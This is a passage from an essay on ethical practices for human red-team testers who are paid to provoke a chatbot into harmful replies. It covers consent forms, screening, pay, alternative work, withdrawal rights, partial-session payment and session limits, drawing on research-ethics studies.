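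The company also needs enough pilot data to justify the rate of severe replies it tells testers to expect. If a pilot of 300 conversations produces no severe replies, the true rate is probably below 1 in 100, but a pilot of 50 could easily miss a rate several times as high. Software can run most of the pilot, as long as the company checks the result against what human testers find in the first week.

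The opening of a consent form for the invented project might then read:

> You would spend four hours a week for 12 weeks trying to make a chatbot write racist abuse, threats and descriptions of torture. You would write the prompts yourself, sometimes pretending to be someone who wants to hurt people. In our pilot, about one conversation in ten produced harmful text and about one in 100 produced something severe, such as a detailed account of torture. At that rate you would read about 120 harmful replies, including 12 severe ones. You may see many more if you are good at this work, and some may be worse than anything in our pilot. Some people who do similar work have had nightmares, unwanted memories or feelings of guilt. This warning will not make the material less upsetting, but it should help you decide whether to do the work.

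The rest of the form would cover the other items, including counselling, contacts, pay and how to stop. The job advertisement should also name the topics, so that people know them before they apply. In *The Prospective Influence of Trait Alexithymia on Intrusive Memories*, participants watched film scenes of extreme violence, and the advertisement, an introductory letter and the consent process all mentioned the graphic content.

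### When to ask again

A tester who signs this form on the first day is consenting based on a forecast of what they will see. Some people don't know their limits until they have passed them. One worker in Qian and colleagues' co-design study was shown a violent fight during a task, and only then realised that they never wanted to see anyone being injured. Consent is better informed once a tester has done some of the work, so the company should ask for it again then.

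The same arithmetic helps decide when to ask testers for consent again. After one week, 37% of testers, or about 15 of the 40, would not yet have seen a severe reply, so asking them then would reveal little about how they cope with one. After two weeks, the figure falls to 13%, or about five testers. Asking at two weeks would also suit a board that initially approved only the first two weeks.

The company should ask testers for consent again whenever the work changes in a way that might have affected their original decision, such as a new topic, a move from text to images, or a version of the model with its safeguards removed. The Common Rule's provision on significant new findings only requires investigators to tell participants about them. In red-teaming, the new finding may be that the work has become much more distressing, and testers could overlook a message that only informs them. They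 should have to agree before they receive the new material, and the company should offer other work to those who refuse.

A rise in the number of severe replies should also count as a change, even if the topic stays the same. Individual testers can't easily detect a rise, because someone who expects one severe reply a week and sees three may just have been unlucky. The company can detect it by combining all the testers' results. The 40 testers have 4,000 conversations a week, which should produce about 40 severe replies. If the conversations are roughly independent, chance alone would rarely push the total above 55. A weekly total of 80 would mean that the rate had probably doubled and that the form's estimate of 12 severe replies per tester was out of date.

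People stop reading consent forms if they see them every few days. A renewed request can be much shorter than the original, because it needs to state only what has changed, with the old and new figures side by side, and what the tester can do instead.

### Forms that protect the employer

Some employers ask workers to sign a document about distressing material mainly to record that the workers knew the risk. *The Verge* reported in January 2020 that Accenture had asked its YouTube content moderators to sign a statement acknowledging that the job could affect their mental health and lead to PTSD. In September 2025, *Business Insider* reported on similar agreements in which xAI tutors training the Grok chatbot acknowledged that they might encounter disturbing material.

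These documents may describe the risk quite clearly. Accenture's statement named PTSD, so it was more explicit than many of the warnings that task designers described to Qian and colleagues. A reviewer who checked only whether workers had been told about the risk might therefore approve the statement.

Research consent forms and acknowledgement forms differ in who takes on obligations. In a consent form, the investigator states what will happen, what help is available and whom to contact, and confirms that the participant may refuse. In an acknowledgement form, the worker declares that they understand the danger, and the employer can produce the signature if the worker complains. The employer's legal protection depends on the country and the contract, but a worker may believe that they have signed away the right to bring a claim. The Common Rule partly prevents this use of the form by banning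 wording that even appears to waive rights.

The timing of the signature also matters. People who read about the material before accepting a job can look for another one. If they get the form only after starting, they may have left their previous job and have rent to pay, so the employer can learn little from their signature about whether they would have chosen the work.

The same document can inform testers and protect the company. One of the designers Qian and colleagues interviewed included a warning "just in case somebody complains", and it may still have helped some workers avoid the task. A company can legitimately keep a record of what it told testers without asking them to accept responsibility for their own injuries. The form should also state what the company will do if the work makes someone ill.

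## Recruiting volunteers: screening, pay and pressure

A consent form only helps people who can refuse. By the time testers read it, the company has decided whom to approach and what to pay, and both decisions affect how freely testers can answer. Psychologists turn away volunteers whom the material might harm, and they usually keep payments modest so that money does not push people into taking part, but employers can't copy either practice directly.

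### Whom psychologists turn away

Researchers who use trauma films screen their volunteers carefully. In *Mechanisms through which sleep influences intrusive memories*, Ogden, Jobson and Drummond (2026) describe a phone call followed by an online questionnaire. They exclude anyone who has ever had a diagnosis of PTSD, who currently has depression or one of several other psychiatric conditions, or who takes medication for depression or anxiety. They also exclude anyone who scores 31 or more on a 20-item checklist of PTSD symptoms. Some other criteria protect the results instead of the volunteers. For instance, people who speak French can't take part, because one of the films has French dialogue without subtitles.

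Most applicants pass this kind of screening. In *Comparing a new visuospatial intervention administered 3 days after a trauma film*, Matura, Kessler and colleagues (2025) excluded eleven applicants who had too many general psychological symptoms and seven who were having psychotherapy or had completed it. Nobody reached the cut-off for PTSD. If no one was excluded for both reasons, health screening removed 18 of about 140 applicants, or 13%. At that rate, a company that wanted 40 testers would need about 46 applicants. But Matura and colleagues recruited at universities and a nursing school, and screening might exclude a larger share of a wider pool.

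*Effects of doxycycline on intrusive experimental trauma memory* used a stricter procedure. The film showed a man's violence against a woman, and all 80 participants were women. The researchers excluded anyone who had ever experienced interpersonal violence, and a physician checked every volunteer's health. One participant still stopped during the film. They also turned away people who regularly watched media depicting sexual violence, presumably because they might react less, though a red-teaming company would often prefer those people.

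People excluded from a study usually lose little. *Trauma-analogue symptom variability predicted by inhibitory control and peritraumatic heart rate*, a Swedish film study that screened out vulnerable people, gave participants vouchers worth 300 kronor, or roughly $30. Someone the company excluded from the invented red-teaming project would lose $960, and perhaps later projects too.

### What an employer may ask

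In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) limits what employers may ask about health. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces these limits, and its *Questions and Answers* explains how they change as someone is hired. Before offering a job, an employer with 15 or more staff may not ask questions that are likely to reveal a disability, even if they relate to the job. After making a conditional offer, and before the person starts work, it may ask such questions if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. Once the person is working, the employer generally needs objective evidence of a problem before asking them, such as signs that a medical condition will stop the person doing the job. The document is older than the 2008 amendments to the ADA, which broadened the definition of disability.

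A company therefore couldn't put Ogden and colleagues' questions in a job application, but it could give every new red-teamer a PTSD checklist after making a conditional offer. If someone's answers raised a concern, it could ask that person related medical questions, as the EEOC confirms in a letter about an applicant with low blood pressure. The ADA limits when the company can withdraw the offer because of what it learns. A company that moves existing staff onto red-teaming normally couldn't give the checklist to all of them, but it can always ask about their general well-being and whether they can do the work.

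These rules may not cover contractors, who do much of the red-teaming. *Employee Medical Exams and Disability-Related Inquiries under the ADA*, a guide for employers, says a person is generally an employee if the organisation controls the means and manner of their work. A company that sets a tester's hours, topics and characters may therefore be an employer even if it hired the tester as a contractor. Where the ADA does not apply, the company can ask more screening questions, but a tester who answers honestly has less protection against losing the work as a result.

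Some people will not answer screening questions honestly. Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, offered 2,275 US adults $5, $10 or $20 for a one-minute survey. When payment did not depend on the answer, 52.2% reported a flu vaccination in the past six months. The figure rose to 63.1% when only vaccinated people could earn the $5. The extra 10.9 percentage points must have come from the 47.8% who had not had the vaccine, which suggests that 22.8% of them lied (10.9 ÷ 47.8). Across all the payments and both versions of the eligibility rule, the estimated share who lied ranged from 10.5% to 22.8%.

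Higher payments did not lead to more lying, so cutting testers' pay might not make their answers more truthful. But nobody in the experiment stood to lose 12 weeks' work, and lying about a flu vaccine probably feels less serious than hiding an illness. A company can't use the results to estimate how many applicants would conceal PTSD, but they do show that it shouldn't treat a clean questionnaire as proof that the work is safe for someone.

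Screening can also exclude people whose experience would make them better testers, such as a woman who has been stalked online. She would lose paid work because of what someone else did to her.

### Filters, experience and self-exclusion

A company can also keep people away from harmful work without asking about their health.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness in red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
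| Medical screening | Can find a risk that the applicant has overlooked | The law limits it, and applicants may conceal problems |
| Self-exclusion | Applicants keep their reasons private | They must know their limits and be able to afford to act on them |
| Content filters | People can refuse one topic and keep other work | Someone has to label every task accurately |
| Restriction to experienced people | Applicants know what the work is like | They may already have had too much exposure |

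The workers in Qian and colleagues' co-design study disagreed about filters. Some preferred to decide task by task, because a filter might leave them with too little work. One wanted to block particular categories, and another was happy to lose tasks to protect their mental health. Few remembered a platform asking about sensitive content when they joined. The researchers showed them a yes-or-no sign-up question, with a note that the platform couldn't guarantee to keep such material away. One worker thought a no should be binding. Another considered that unrealistic for explicit material in general, but wanted the platform to enforce a refusal of racist content, which had harmed them.

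One task designer expected most workers to switch on a filter for sensitive tasks, which would leave too few participants. If that is right, many of the people now doing these tasks would rather not, and the designer is relying on them having no easy way to refuse.

Another designer pointed out that "sensitive content" is so broad that a filter would hide tasks many workers wouldn't mind. Filters for individual topics would solve this, and one platform was considering them, but its representative said they would need large, accurately labelled sets of tasks. Filtering by topic is easier for a red-teaming company than for a platform with thousands of clients, because the company chooses its own topics. The company still can't filter out a model's reply that strays into another topic.

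Sign-up preferences also go out of date. Prolific asks people when they join whether they will take part in studies that involve deception, and according to *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, 87% agree. Many of the participants in that experiment had answered several months earlier, so they probably weren't thinking about deception when they took part. A tester who agrees to violent material at sign-up has not consented to a project about torture months later.

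Some platform staff and task designers wanted to reserve difficult work for experienced people. One platform representative would have restricted self-harm tasks to experts and suggested that counter-terrorism workers would be better prepared for disturbing material. Two designers favoured workers with a good record on similar tasks. Experienced people know more about what they are accepting, but they may also have more exposure already. A counter-terrorism analyst may spend all day looking at violent material, and four more hours a week could be worse for them than for a beginner. An employer might also mistake numbness for resilience. One worker in the study had become used to harmful content, and a designer worried that numbness could make workers less attentive to their own well-being.

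Some workers learn their limits only by crossing them, like the worker who was shown a violent fight. Others may know their limits and carry on. One worker said that many colleagues don't care whether a task is sensitive and just want to "collect their money". Many designers, however, assumed that workers know their own limits, and one thought that a week of this work would be enough for people to say what upsets them.

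For most projects, the best starting point is to let applicants rule out topics themselves, which is lawful and doesn't bar anyone because of their past. To help them choose, the company can pay them for a short trial on milder material and offer a talk with an outside clinician who reports nothing back. For the harshest topics, the company may also be justified in asking health questions after making a conditional offer. But letting people rule out topics fails if they can't afford to turn down work.

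### Whether high pay corrupts consent

Research ethics has traditionally treated generous payment as a threat to consent. St. Louis Public Radio quotes a guidebook for review boards, which warns that overly attractive offers "may blind prospective subjects to the risks". *Ethical Considerations Regarding Financial Incentives in Plastic Surgery-Related Health Research* quotes Canada's national policy, which similarly says that incentives should not be large enough to encourage "reckless disregard of risks".

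Some of the task designers in Qian and colleagues' co-design study shared this fear. One thought extra money would make people who are sensitive to disturbing content accept it "without even looking back". Another would have paid a premium without advertising it, because workers who knew the task paid more might ignore the warning.

Experiments give little evidence that money makes people overlook risks. In *Informative inducement*, Cryder, London and colleagues (2010) ran three experiments that varied the payment for potentially risky studies. Higher payments made people more willing to take part, but also made them think the study was riskier and spend longer looking at information about the risks. Participants seem to have taken high pay as a sign of risk. George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, made the converse point in Washington University in St. Louis' *Human guinea pigs link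 pay and risk levels*, that people assume a study that doesn't pay much isn't risky.

If red-teamers also see higher pay as a sign of risk, hiding the premium would remove a useful warning. They might assume the work is as harmless as labelling photographs of furniture if both jobs pay the same. However, the experiments measured people's interest in taking part, and spending longer reading about a risk doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision.

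*Does high pay equal "undue inducement"?* (2024) reports two experiments by Sandro Ambuehl, with 671 and 406 participants. In one, people who were offered more money to eat insects were more likely to look for encouragement to go ahead. Ambuehl argues that a rational person might do this too, so it doesn't prove that the money harmed anyone. A substantial minority of participants made bad decisions, but higher pay did not worsen them in a way that would justify capping it. Together with Cryder and colleagues' results, this suggests that well-paid people do look at the information, though perhaps in the hope of being reassured. This is another reason to open the consent form with the number of severe replies.

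The best evidence comes from RETAIN, a study that randomly varied the payments offered to patients eligible for two real clinical trials. In a trial of ways to stop smoking, 22% of patients agreed to take part when offered nothing extra, 36% when offered $200, and 47% when offered $500. Money made no clear difference in a hospital trial that encouraged patients to walk, where 45% agreed when offered nothing, 48% when offered $100, and 43% when offered $300.

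RETAIN found no sign in either trial that higher payments led patients to overlook risk. Higher payments did not detectably narrow the gap in willingness to enrol between patients who thought a trial was dangerous and those who thought it was safe, and the results were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. Patients who were offered more did not spend less time on the risk sections of the consent form, and payment did not influence poorer patients noticeably more. *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* (Benson, Patel and colleagues, 2026) later used the same data to show that payments were associated with a smaller gap in enrolment between Black and White patients, which is encouraging for a company that wants a diverse group of testers.

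In *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned that people can understand a risk and still accept it against their will. They accept that payment doesn't generally distort people's view of risk, and they think researchers can deal with concealment by other means, such as checking eligibility objectively. But they argue that an offer can also be wrong because it is irresistible. Their example is someone who understands everything on the consent form, distrusts the researchers and doesn't want to join the trial, but can't turn the money down. We can't tell from RETAIN how many of the extra patients who agreed for $500 were in this position, because its figures don't separate reluctant consent from enthusiastic consent.

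Al and colleagues conclude that incentives should be small, and suggest a limit of 100 euros until better evidence is available. The limit covers only money that researchers add purely to persuade people to take part, on top of expenses and compensation for their time and trouble. Al and colleagues agree that too little compensation can be exploitative. A red-teamer's wage is compensation, so the limit would not justify lowering it. It would apply only to something like a $500 bonus for signing up to the torture topic.

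Defenders of higher payments point out that nobody objects when people take ordinary jobs for money. Al and colleagues reply that joining a trial differs from most jobs because it requires no skill and involves letting others use one's body. Red-teaming does require skill, which makes it more like a job, and there is nothing wrong with doing it for the money. Al and colleagues also accept that some people go to the office reluctantly. However, red-teaming can cause nightmares, which office work rarely does. The more harm a board expects from a project, the less willing it should be to let reluctant people take part.

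### What a fair premium would be

One worker in Qian and colleagues' co-design study reported earning $12.50 an hour for work with sensitive content. Four workers suggested rates of $30 to $50. A task designer proposed that platforms charge 2–5% more for such tasks, but another designer considered that increase negligible. These views come from a few people, and the researchers paid every participant $30 for a session of about an hour, which may have influenced the workers' idea of a fair rate.

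For the 48 hours that each tester works in the invented project, the suggestions come to very different amounts.

| Hourly rate | Total per tester | Extra compared with $20 |
|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $960.00 | None |
| $20.40 (2% more) | $979.20 | $19.20 |
| $21.00 (5% more) | $1,008.00 | $48.00 |
| $30.00 | $1,440.00 | $480.00 |
| $50.00 | $2,400.00 | $1,440.00 |

A premium of 2–5% is 40 cents to $1 an hour. If a tester reads 12 severe replies over the project, that comes to between $1.60 and $4 per reply. An extra dollar an hour is unlikely to persuade anyone to read descriptions of torture against their better judgement, but it wouldn't compensate them for a week of bad sleep either. Workers might not even receive the premium, since the designer was describing what platforms should charge.

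A rate of $30 to $50 an hour is harder to refuse, so the designers' worry about pressure becomes more reasonable. If severe topics pay $50 and everything else pays $20, testers who are short of money, and so least free to refuse, will choose the most harmful work. The company can avoid this by paying all testers the higher rate, whichever topics they accept. Those who take severe topics could have shorter sessions or paid rest. Extra rest partly compensates for the burden, but it won't tempt someone who needs rent money the way an extra $30 an hour would.

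The company should also pay testers by the hour, not for each harmful reply they get from the model. A bonus for each such reply would reward testers for seeing more distressing material and penalise them for avoiding a topic they find unbearable.

### When testers can't afford to refuse

The designers' fear that money will make workers overlook risks draws attention away from what happens to workers who refuse. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and found that 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and 25% relied on public assistance. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435 a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for any of that time. Workers with grievances may have been more likely to answer the survey.

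For workers like these, refusing a task often means going back to an unpaid queue. The invented project pays $80 a week, which is 18% of the median worker's weekly pay. Some people could manage without that money, but a contractor who red-teams for 30 hours a week would lose nearly all their pay. Very high pay doesn't always remove the pressure either. Bianet describes specialists who earn $150 an hour or more for training AI models, but whose position is precarious. If refusing one project might mean never hearing from the broker again, a higher rate means they could lose more income by refusing.

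Ratings add to the pressure. In their study of 23 task designers, Qian and colleagues explain that platforms score workers on quality, and that the scores affect which tasks workers can get and what they earn. Some workers do extra work to protect their scores. Amazon Mechanical Turk has no equivalent system for rating task designers, so a worker can't easily find out whether a designer punishes people who refuse. Rewards can also add pressure. A platform executive in the co-design study suggested rewarding some workers with informational interviews or letters of recommendation, and anyone who hopes to work in AI would find it hard to say no to a person who might recommend them.

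Al and colleagues cite several studies of healthy people who take part in drug trials professionally, most of them from poorer groups. These people depend on the payments and go from one trial to the next, so they resemble crowdworkers more closely than RETAIN's patients do. RETAIN's reassuring results may not apply to them.

Some of these volunteers take part in several studies at once, which *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* calls "overvolunteering". Each study may be reasonably safe, but no single research team sees the combined risk. The same can happen in red-teaming. A worker with four projects like the invented one would spend 16 hours a week on them and could expect 480 harmful replies in 12 weeks, 48 of them severe. Each company's form would mention only 120 harmful replies, 12 of them severe.

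Al and colleagues mention that researchers can use registries to detect people who enrol in trials they should not join. A registry of red-teamers could work the same way, but companies might use it as a blacklist. It would be simpler to ask testers how many hours a week they spend on distressing material elsewhere, and promise not to drop anyone because of the answer. The company could then give heavily exposed testers milder topics for the same pay.

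Higher pay may also reduce overvolunteering. A worker needs almost 22 hours of red-teaming to earn $435 at $20 an hour, but about 11 at $40. Some people would use the higher rate to earn more instead of working less, but they would have the choice. This is a good reason not to use low pay to protect workers. Low pay doesn't make poor workers less dependent on the income, and it may lead them to accept more of the harmful work.

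### Offering harmless work instead

Many psychology students can't easily refuse to take part in studies, because they must do so to pass a course. The APA's code requires psychologists to protect students and subordinates from adverse consequences if they decline. When participation is a course requirement, psychologists must also offer students an equitable alternative, such as a short written assignment. The alternative has to be comparable, because if students must choose between an hour of unpleasant pictures and a ten-hour essay, almost all of them will choose the pictures, and their consent will show only that they preferred the pictures to the essay.

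A platform executive in Qian and colleagues' study proposed giving workers five extra harmless questions if they refused a harmful one. Workers who avoided harm would therefore do more work for the same pay than those who exposed themselves to it.

Whether this offer is fair depends on how long the questions take. Suppose every question takes two minutes and harmless work pays $20 an hour. A worker would earn $3.33 for answering five harmless questions in ten minutes, or the same amount for answering one harmful question in two minutes. The harmful work would therefore pay $100 an hour, five times the normal rate. A worker with bills to pay and limited time would feel much the same pressure as if the company had advertised $100 an hour. Hourly pay would be equal only if the five harmless questions took no longer than the harmful one.

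The alternative work should therefore offer the same hours and hourly pay as the red-teaming, and the company needs enough of it. Qian and colleagues doubt that platforms could supply enough harmless tasks. A company with its own red-teaming project is better placed because the project creates such tasks, including checking the transcripts that the automated grader didn't flag or testing the chatbot on tax advice.

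Suppose ten of the 40 testers refuse the distressing topics. Giving each of them 48 hours of other work at $20 an hour would cost $9,600. Reading 1,000 unflagged transcripts at 25 an hour takes only 40 hours, which would not fill even one tester's 48 hours. The company would have to find more work or pay for some that it doesn't strictly need. If it also hired ten replacements for the distressing topics, the $9,600 would add 25% to the original wage bill of $38,400. That is a substantial cost, but if the company doesn't cover it, the testers who refuse will lose wages.

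A company that hires specialists for a single short test may have no equal alternative work to offer those who decline. It can instead pay a fee to people who decline after reading the full consent form, perhaps equal to the first week's pay. A few people would apply just to collect the fee, so the company might limit it to applicants who have passed the other selection stages.

### When a yes is voluntary

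A tester's consent is voluntary if refusing would not have affected their pay, rating or chance of future work. The company must arrange this before asking, by having alternative work ready and stating in writing that a refusal won't count against anyone. Testers should be able to refuse a single topic without giving a reason, and should report to someone who has no say over their next contract. They need to know these terms before they give up another job. Mercor's advertisement describes its higher-sensitivity projects as optional, but contractors can't judge how optional they are without knowing what work remains for those who decline.

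The company should also check how many people use these arrangements. If nobody ever declines, something is probably wrong, because some people refuse distressing or unwelcome material even when they have little reason to fear it. About 4% of the students in Kimble and colleagues' experiment did not read the passage about assault, and 13% of Prolific's users do not agree to studies with deception.

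The absence of refusals in a single project doesn't prove much. If 4% of testers would refuse when completely free to do so, there is about a 20% chance that none of a project's 40 testers would. If 13% would refuse, the chance is only 0.4%. Over five such projects with 200 different testers, a lack of refusals would be very unlikely even at the 4% rate. What refusals show also depends on when the company counts them. A frank job advertisement will deter many people who would have refused, which may explain unanimous agreement on the first day. Refusals are more informative when the company offers a new, harsher topic to people who already depend on the work.

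If testers with another salary often decline the harshest topics and those without one never do, the second group probably accepts them because they need the money. Al and colleagues suggest looking at regret and dropout rates, since people who feel that a decision was not really theirs are more likely to regret it or leave. In red-teaming, a low dropout rate could also mean that testers can't afford to leave. An outsider could therefore ask testers anonymously whether they would have chosen the same topics if harmless work had paid the same. Many will say no because harmless work is more pleasant. But if they add that they were afraid to refuse, the company should stop assigning the severe topics until it has removed the reason for that fear.

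## Letting people stop

A tester can agree freely to a red-teaming project and then find, after a few sessions, that they can't bear it. Research participants have the right to withdraw. That right is harder to give testers, because someone who stops paid work may lose wages, a good rating or the next contract.

### What withdrawal covers in research

The Common Rule gives participants the right to stop without losing anything they are already owed. A less familiar provision requires researchers, where appropriate, to tell participants what the consequences of withdrawing would be and how their participation would end in an orderly way. This matters most in medicine, where a patient who suddenly stops taking a drug may come to harm. Benbunan-Fich (2023) quotes the provision in *To Pay or Not to Pay*, a paper on crowdworkers who drop out of studies.

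Participants don't have to explain why they are leaving a study. The University of Illinois' *Early Withdrawal Form* (2019), for psychology students who take part in studies for course credit, makes giving a reason optional. The advising office can sign the form instead of the researcher, so a student may not have to face the person whose study they left. The University of Illinois (2021) also allows prorated credit for students who miss the later parts of a multi-part study.

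Some participants can also have their data removed, though the Common Rule's wording on withdrawal doesn't mention this. Prolific asks researchers to delete the data of anyone who withdraws consent.

A participant who withdraws from a one-hour picture study loses almost nothing, and the researcher can recruit someone else. Researchers sometimes lose more than the participant does, because a comparison can become misleading if more people drop out of one experimental group than another. Benbunan-Fich cites Zhou and Fishbach, who lost 20–30% of the participants in their own studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

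In red-teaming, stopping early usually hurts the tester more than the company. A tester who stops after six conversations has still given the company six usable attacks. But the tester may lose the session's pay, and may worry about being passed over for the next project.

### What happens to crowdworkers who stop

One worker in Qian and colleagues' co-design study found part of a task stressful but had "no option than to complete it", and wished they could have skipped that part. Three others thought people who leave because of the content should receive at least part of the pay. One of them argued that the designer's idea of "sensitive" may be much milder than the worker's, so the worker shouldn't bear the cost of the difference. Another worker would give up the money to escape a harmful task, but objected to any further penalty.

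Task designers differ over what they owe people who leave. One designer in the co-design study would still want to use unfinished work and thought it reasonable to pay for it. Another, interviewed by Qian and colleagues for *Locating Risk*, told workers they could leave at any time and quitting wouldn't affect them negatively, but those who left lost the pay.

The research platform Prolific lets participants leave, or "return", a study whenever they like and for any reason, including a change of mind, but they receive no payment for it. Prolific's *Can I make partial payments to participants?* says people deserve part of the money if, for example, a technical fault stops them or they are left without a partner in a study that needs one. Distress isn't among the examples, so a participant who is too upset to continue has a weaker claim to partial payment than one whose study crashes.

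Returning a study at least protects a worker's record. Prolific penalises participants when researchers reject their work, and removes those with too many rejections, but it doesn't count a return as a rejection. On CloudResearch Connect, another recruitment platform, returned projects don't affect a worker's quality score, according to CloudResearch's *Responding to Timed Out or Returned Projects*. But researchers can't approve returned projects for payment, so workers have to ask for a bonus instead.

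Mechanical Turk had much the same arrangement until it closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). Benbunan-Fich explains that unfinished tasks didn't lower a worker's approval rate, the main measure of reputation, but did count towards a separate abandonment rate, which few researchers used to choose workers. She concludes that workers could leave freely, and that any who feared for their approval rate were mistaken. But a mistaken fear can still keep someone in a task, and Mechanical Turk had no built-in way to pay for a partly finished task.

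Someone with no other income can't easily stop if stopping means losing pay. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes relying on the platform as a full-time job after an illness made it necessary to work from home, and having "no meaningful choice" about the low pay.

### Four things a tester may want to stop

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft recommend that AI red teams have "processes that enable operators to disengage when needed", because testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material. They don't describe the processes. "Disengage" could mean skipping one conversation, ending a session, giving up a topic or leaving the project, and a company can offer any of these without the others.

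| What the tester stops | Interface | Pay | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | A button on every screen that closes it and hides the text | The clock keeps running | A skip doesn't count as a failed attack |
| The session | An exit button that saves the work, with no questions first | At least the time worked | An early exit doesn't count as poor work |
| A topic | A list of topics that testers can switch off at any time | The same hours and rate for other work | No comparison with people who still do the topic |
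| The project | A way to leave without contacting the manager | Everything earned so far, without delay | The same chance of later invitations |

Workers may want to skip part of a task without leaving it altogether. One designer interviewed for *Locating Risk* paused workers midway and asked whether they wanted to continue, but a worker who objected to a single passage could have avoided it only by ending the study there.

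The University of North Texas made the opposite choice in a consent form that Benbunan-Fich quotes. Participants could skip any question but had to reach the final screen to get their payment code. Someone could therefore be paid after skipping every question, while someone who carefully answered half of them and then closed the window might get nothing.

The right to skip a conversation is the cheapest of these to grant. At 25 conversations an hour, each takes 2.4 minutes, so skipping one costs the company at most 80 cents in wages. But a tester whose whole queue is about self-harm needs to be able to leave the topic, because skipping single conversations doesn't help.

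Testers can feel pressure from colleagues to stay on a topic, even if the company applies none. If four testers share the severe material and one stops, each of the other three has a third more to do. With 12 testers, the increase is only 9%. The company should reduce its target or bring in a reserve tester when someone leaves, so that nobody carries on out of guilt.

A tester who leaves the project needs an orderly exit, as does a patient who leaves a clinical trial. The company should pay them promptly and tell them how long they can still use the counselling. Some workers may also have a legal right to refuse dangerous work, but testers shouldn't have to know the law to be able to stop.

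### What a tester earns at minute 15

Suppose a tester in the invented project stops 15 minutes into a one-hour session that pays $20. A company that pays only for completed sessions would give the tester nothing, and one that pays for time worked would give $5. A company that made a promise like the one UMass makes to participants in picture studies would give the full $20.

The promise to pay people who drop out is less common in online research than on campus. Benbunan-Fich searched the research-ethics websites of 146 leading US research universities and found that only 24 had guidance on Mechanical Turk samples. Of these, 13 set conditions for payment, and few said what to do about people who drop out. Notre Dame let researchers pay them partly or not at all, and Chicago left the amount to the research team.

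The payment rule also determines how much a tester gains by carrying on.

| Tester stops at | Completion pay | Pro rata | Full promise | Hourly rate for finishing, under completion pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 15 | $0 | $5.00 | $20 | $26.67 |
| Minute 30 | $0 | $10.00 | $20 | $40.00 |
| Minute 45 | $0 | $15.00 | $20 | $80.00 |
| Minute 55 | $0 | $18.33 | $20 | $240.00 |

Under completion pay, the pressure to continue grows throughout the session, so it is strongest when testers have read the most. At minute 45, a tester who stays another 15 minutes earns $20, or $80 an hour. Benbunan-Fich sees an advantage in not paying dropouts, because it gives them a reason to leave as soon as they decide against a task. That works for people who dislike a survey from the first page, but a tester's worst conversation may come at minute 50.

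Her main argument is that people who drop out merely forgo money they would have earned by finishing, so refusing to pay them isn't a penalty. She adds that paying them from a fixed budget leaves less for those who finish, and that every form of part-payment is open to abuse. People might consent and then quit to collect a flat fee, sit idle to collect an hourly one, or click through the questions if payment depends on progress.

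These points are reasonable for the studies she has in mind, which are short and pose minimal risk. Participants are told fully what to expect, and researchers can't use an unfinished questionnaire. She accepts that part-payment is sensible for studies with several parts. A red-teaming project may have 48 sessions and poses a greater risk, and nobody can list the chatbot's replies in advance. The company can also use almost everything a tester produces before stopping. If it keeps six attacks and pays nothing, the tester has done 15 minutes of unpaid work.

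Completion pay can also waste the company's money. A tester who wants to leave but needs the $20 can spend the remaining 45 minutes typing prompts that are unlikely to produce anything upsetting. Benbunan-Fich recognises a similar risk, that people who can't afford to drop out will finish carelessly.

Pro rata pay removes the rising pressure, since every extra minute earns the same 33 cents. Some testers might leave a session open while doing something else, but the company can see from the log when they last typed. Paying by the conversation would reward rushing, and a tester who needed a few minutes to recover would earn less. But even with pro rata pay, a tester who stops at minute 15 because the company's material upset them loses $15.

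The full promise removes that loss but is easy to exploit in repeated work. A tester who left all 48 sessions after one minute would earn $960 for 48 minutes' work. Psychologists can make this promise partly because a participant in a single picture study can abuse it only once.

A company could combine the two rules by giving full pay for the first four sessions each tester leaves early and pro rata pay after that. Even if all 40 testers left four sessions at the start, the company would lose only $3,200, or 8% of the wage bill. It wouldn't need to ask anyone for a reason. Someone who uses all four exits in the first fortnight probably needs different work, and the company should offer it without treating the exits as misconduct.

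Some platforms let researchers pay people who stop early. CloudResearch lets selected researchers build several exit points into a project, each with its own payment, and requires at least $7.50 an hour for any part a worker completes, unless the researcher removes the worker for poor-quality data. On Prolific, researchers make part-payments as bonuses, at a minimum of $8 an hour. At that rate, the tester who stops at minute 15 could receive as little as $2, so the company should promise its own rate in the consent form. On a platform that pays only for finished tasks, the company can divide the hour into four 15-minute tasks at $5 each.

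### Numbness, session limits and breaks

A right to stop without penalty protects only people who notice that they should use it, and those who have grown numb may not. Distress doesn't always make people stop either. One worker in Qian and colleagues' co-design study was so stressed by a task that they just wanted to finish it. A tester may also be so absorbed in an attack that is about to succeed that they don't notice the effects until that night.

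A session limit protects people without relying on their judgement. Neither of Qian and colleagues' studies tested limits or breaks, so the evidence for them is indirect. For example, Zhang and colleagues' survey linked longer stretches of work to worse sleep. That doesn't prove that shorter stretches would improve anyone's sleep, but a limit is easy to try.

Sessions in the invented project last one hour, but unless the company sets a daily limit, a tester could do all four in one afternoon. Spreading them over four days would reduce the hours each day but bring the work closer to daily exposure, which stood out in the survey of moderators at a single company. A plausible compromise is two sessions on each of two days, with a break in between, which the company could adjust after seeing how testers fare.

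The company can also limit how many severe replies a tester sees in a session. Suppose it ends a session, on full pay, as soon as an automated grader has flagged two. If one conversation in 100 produces a severe reply, this would happen in about 2.6% of sessions, or 50 of the 1,920. The lost work would cost at most $1,000. In practice severe replies cluster, so the limit would take effect more often. A skilled tester who gets them three times as often would reach it in about 17% of sessions, or eight times over the project. The session must end on full pay because the limit would otherwise cut the wages of the best testers.

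Breaks should be paid. If a tester on $20 an hour works for 50 minutes and then takes ten minutes unpaid, they earn $16.67 for the hour, and some people will fill the break with other work. Breaks should also be compulsory, so that nobody has to justify taking one. In Spence and colleagues' survey, moderators who felt bad about taking breaks were more distressed. Some testers will resent being interrupted in the middle of an attack, so the break should start when the current conversation ends.

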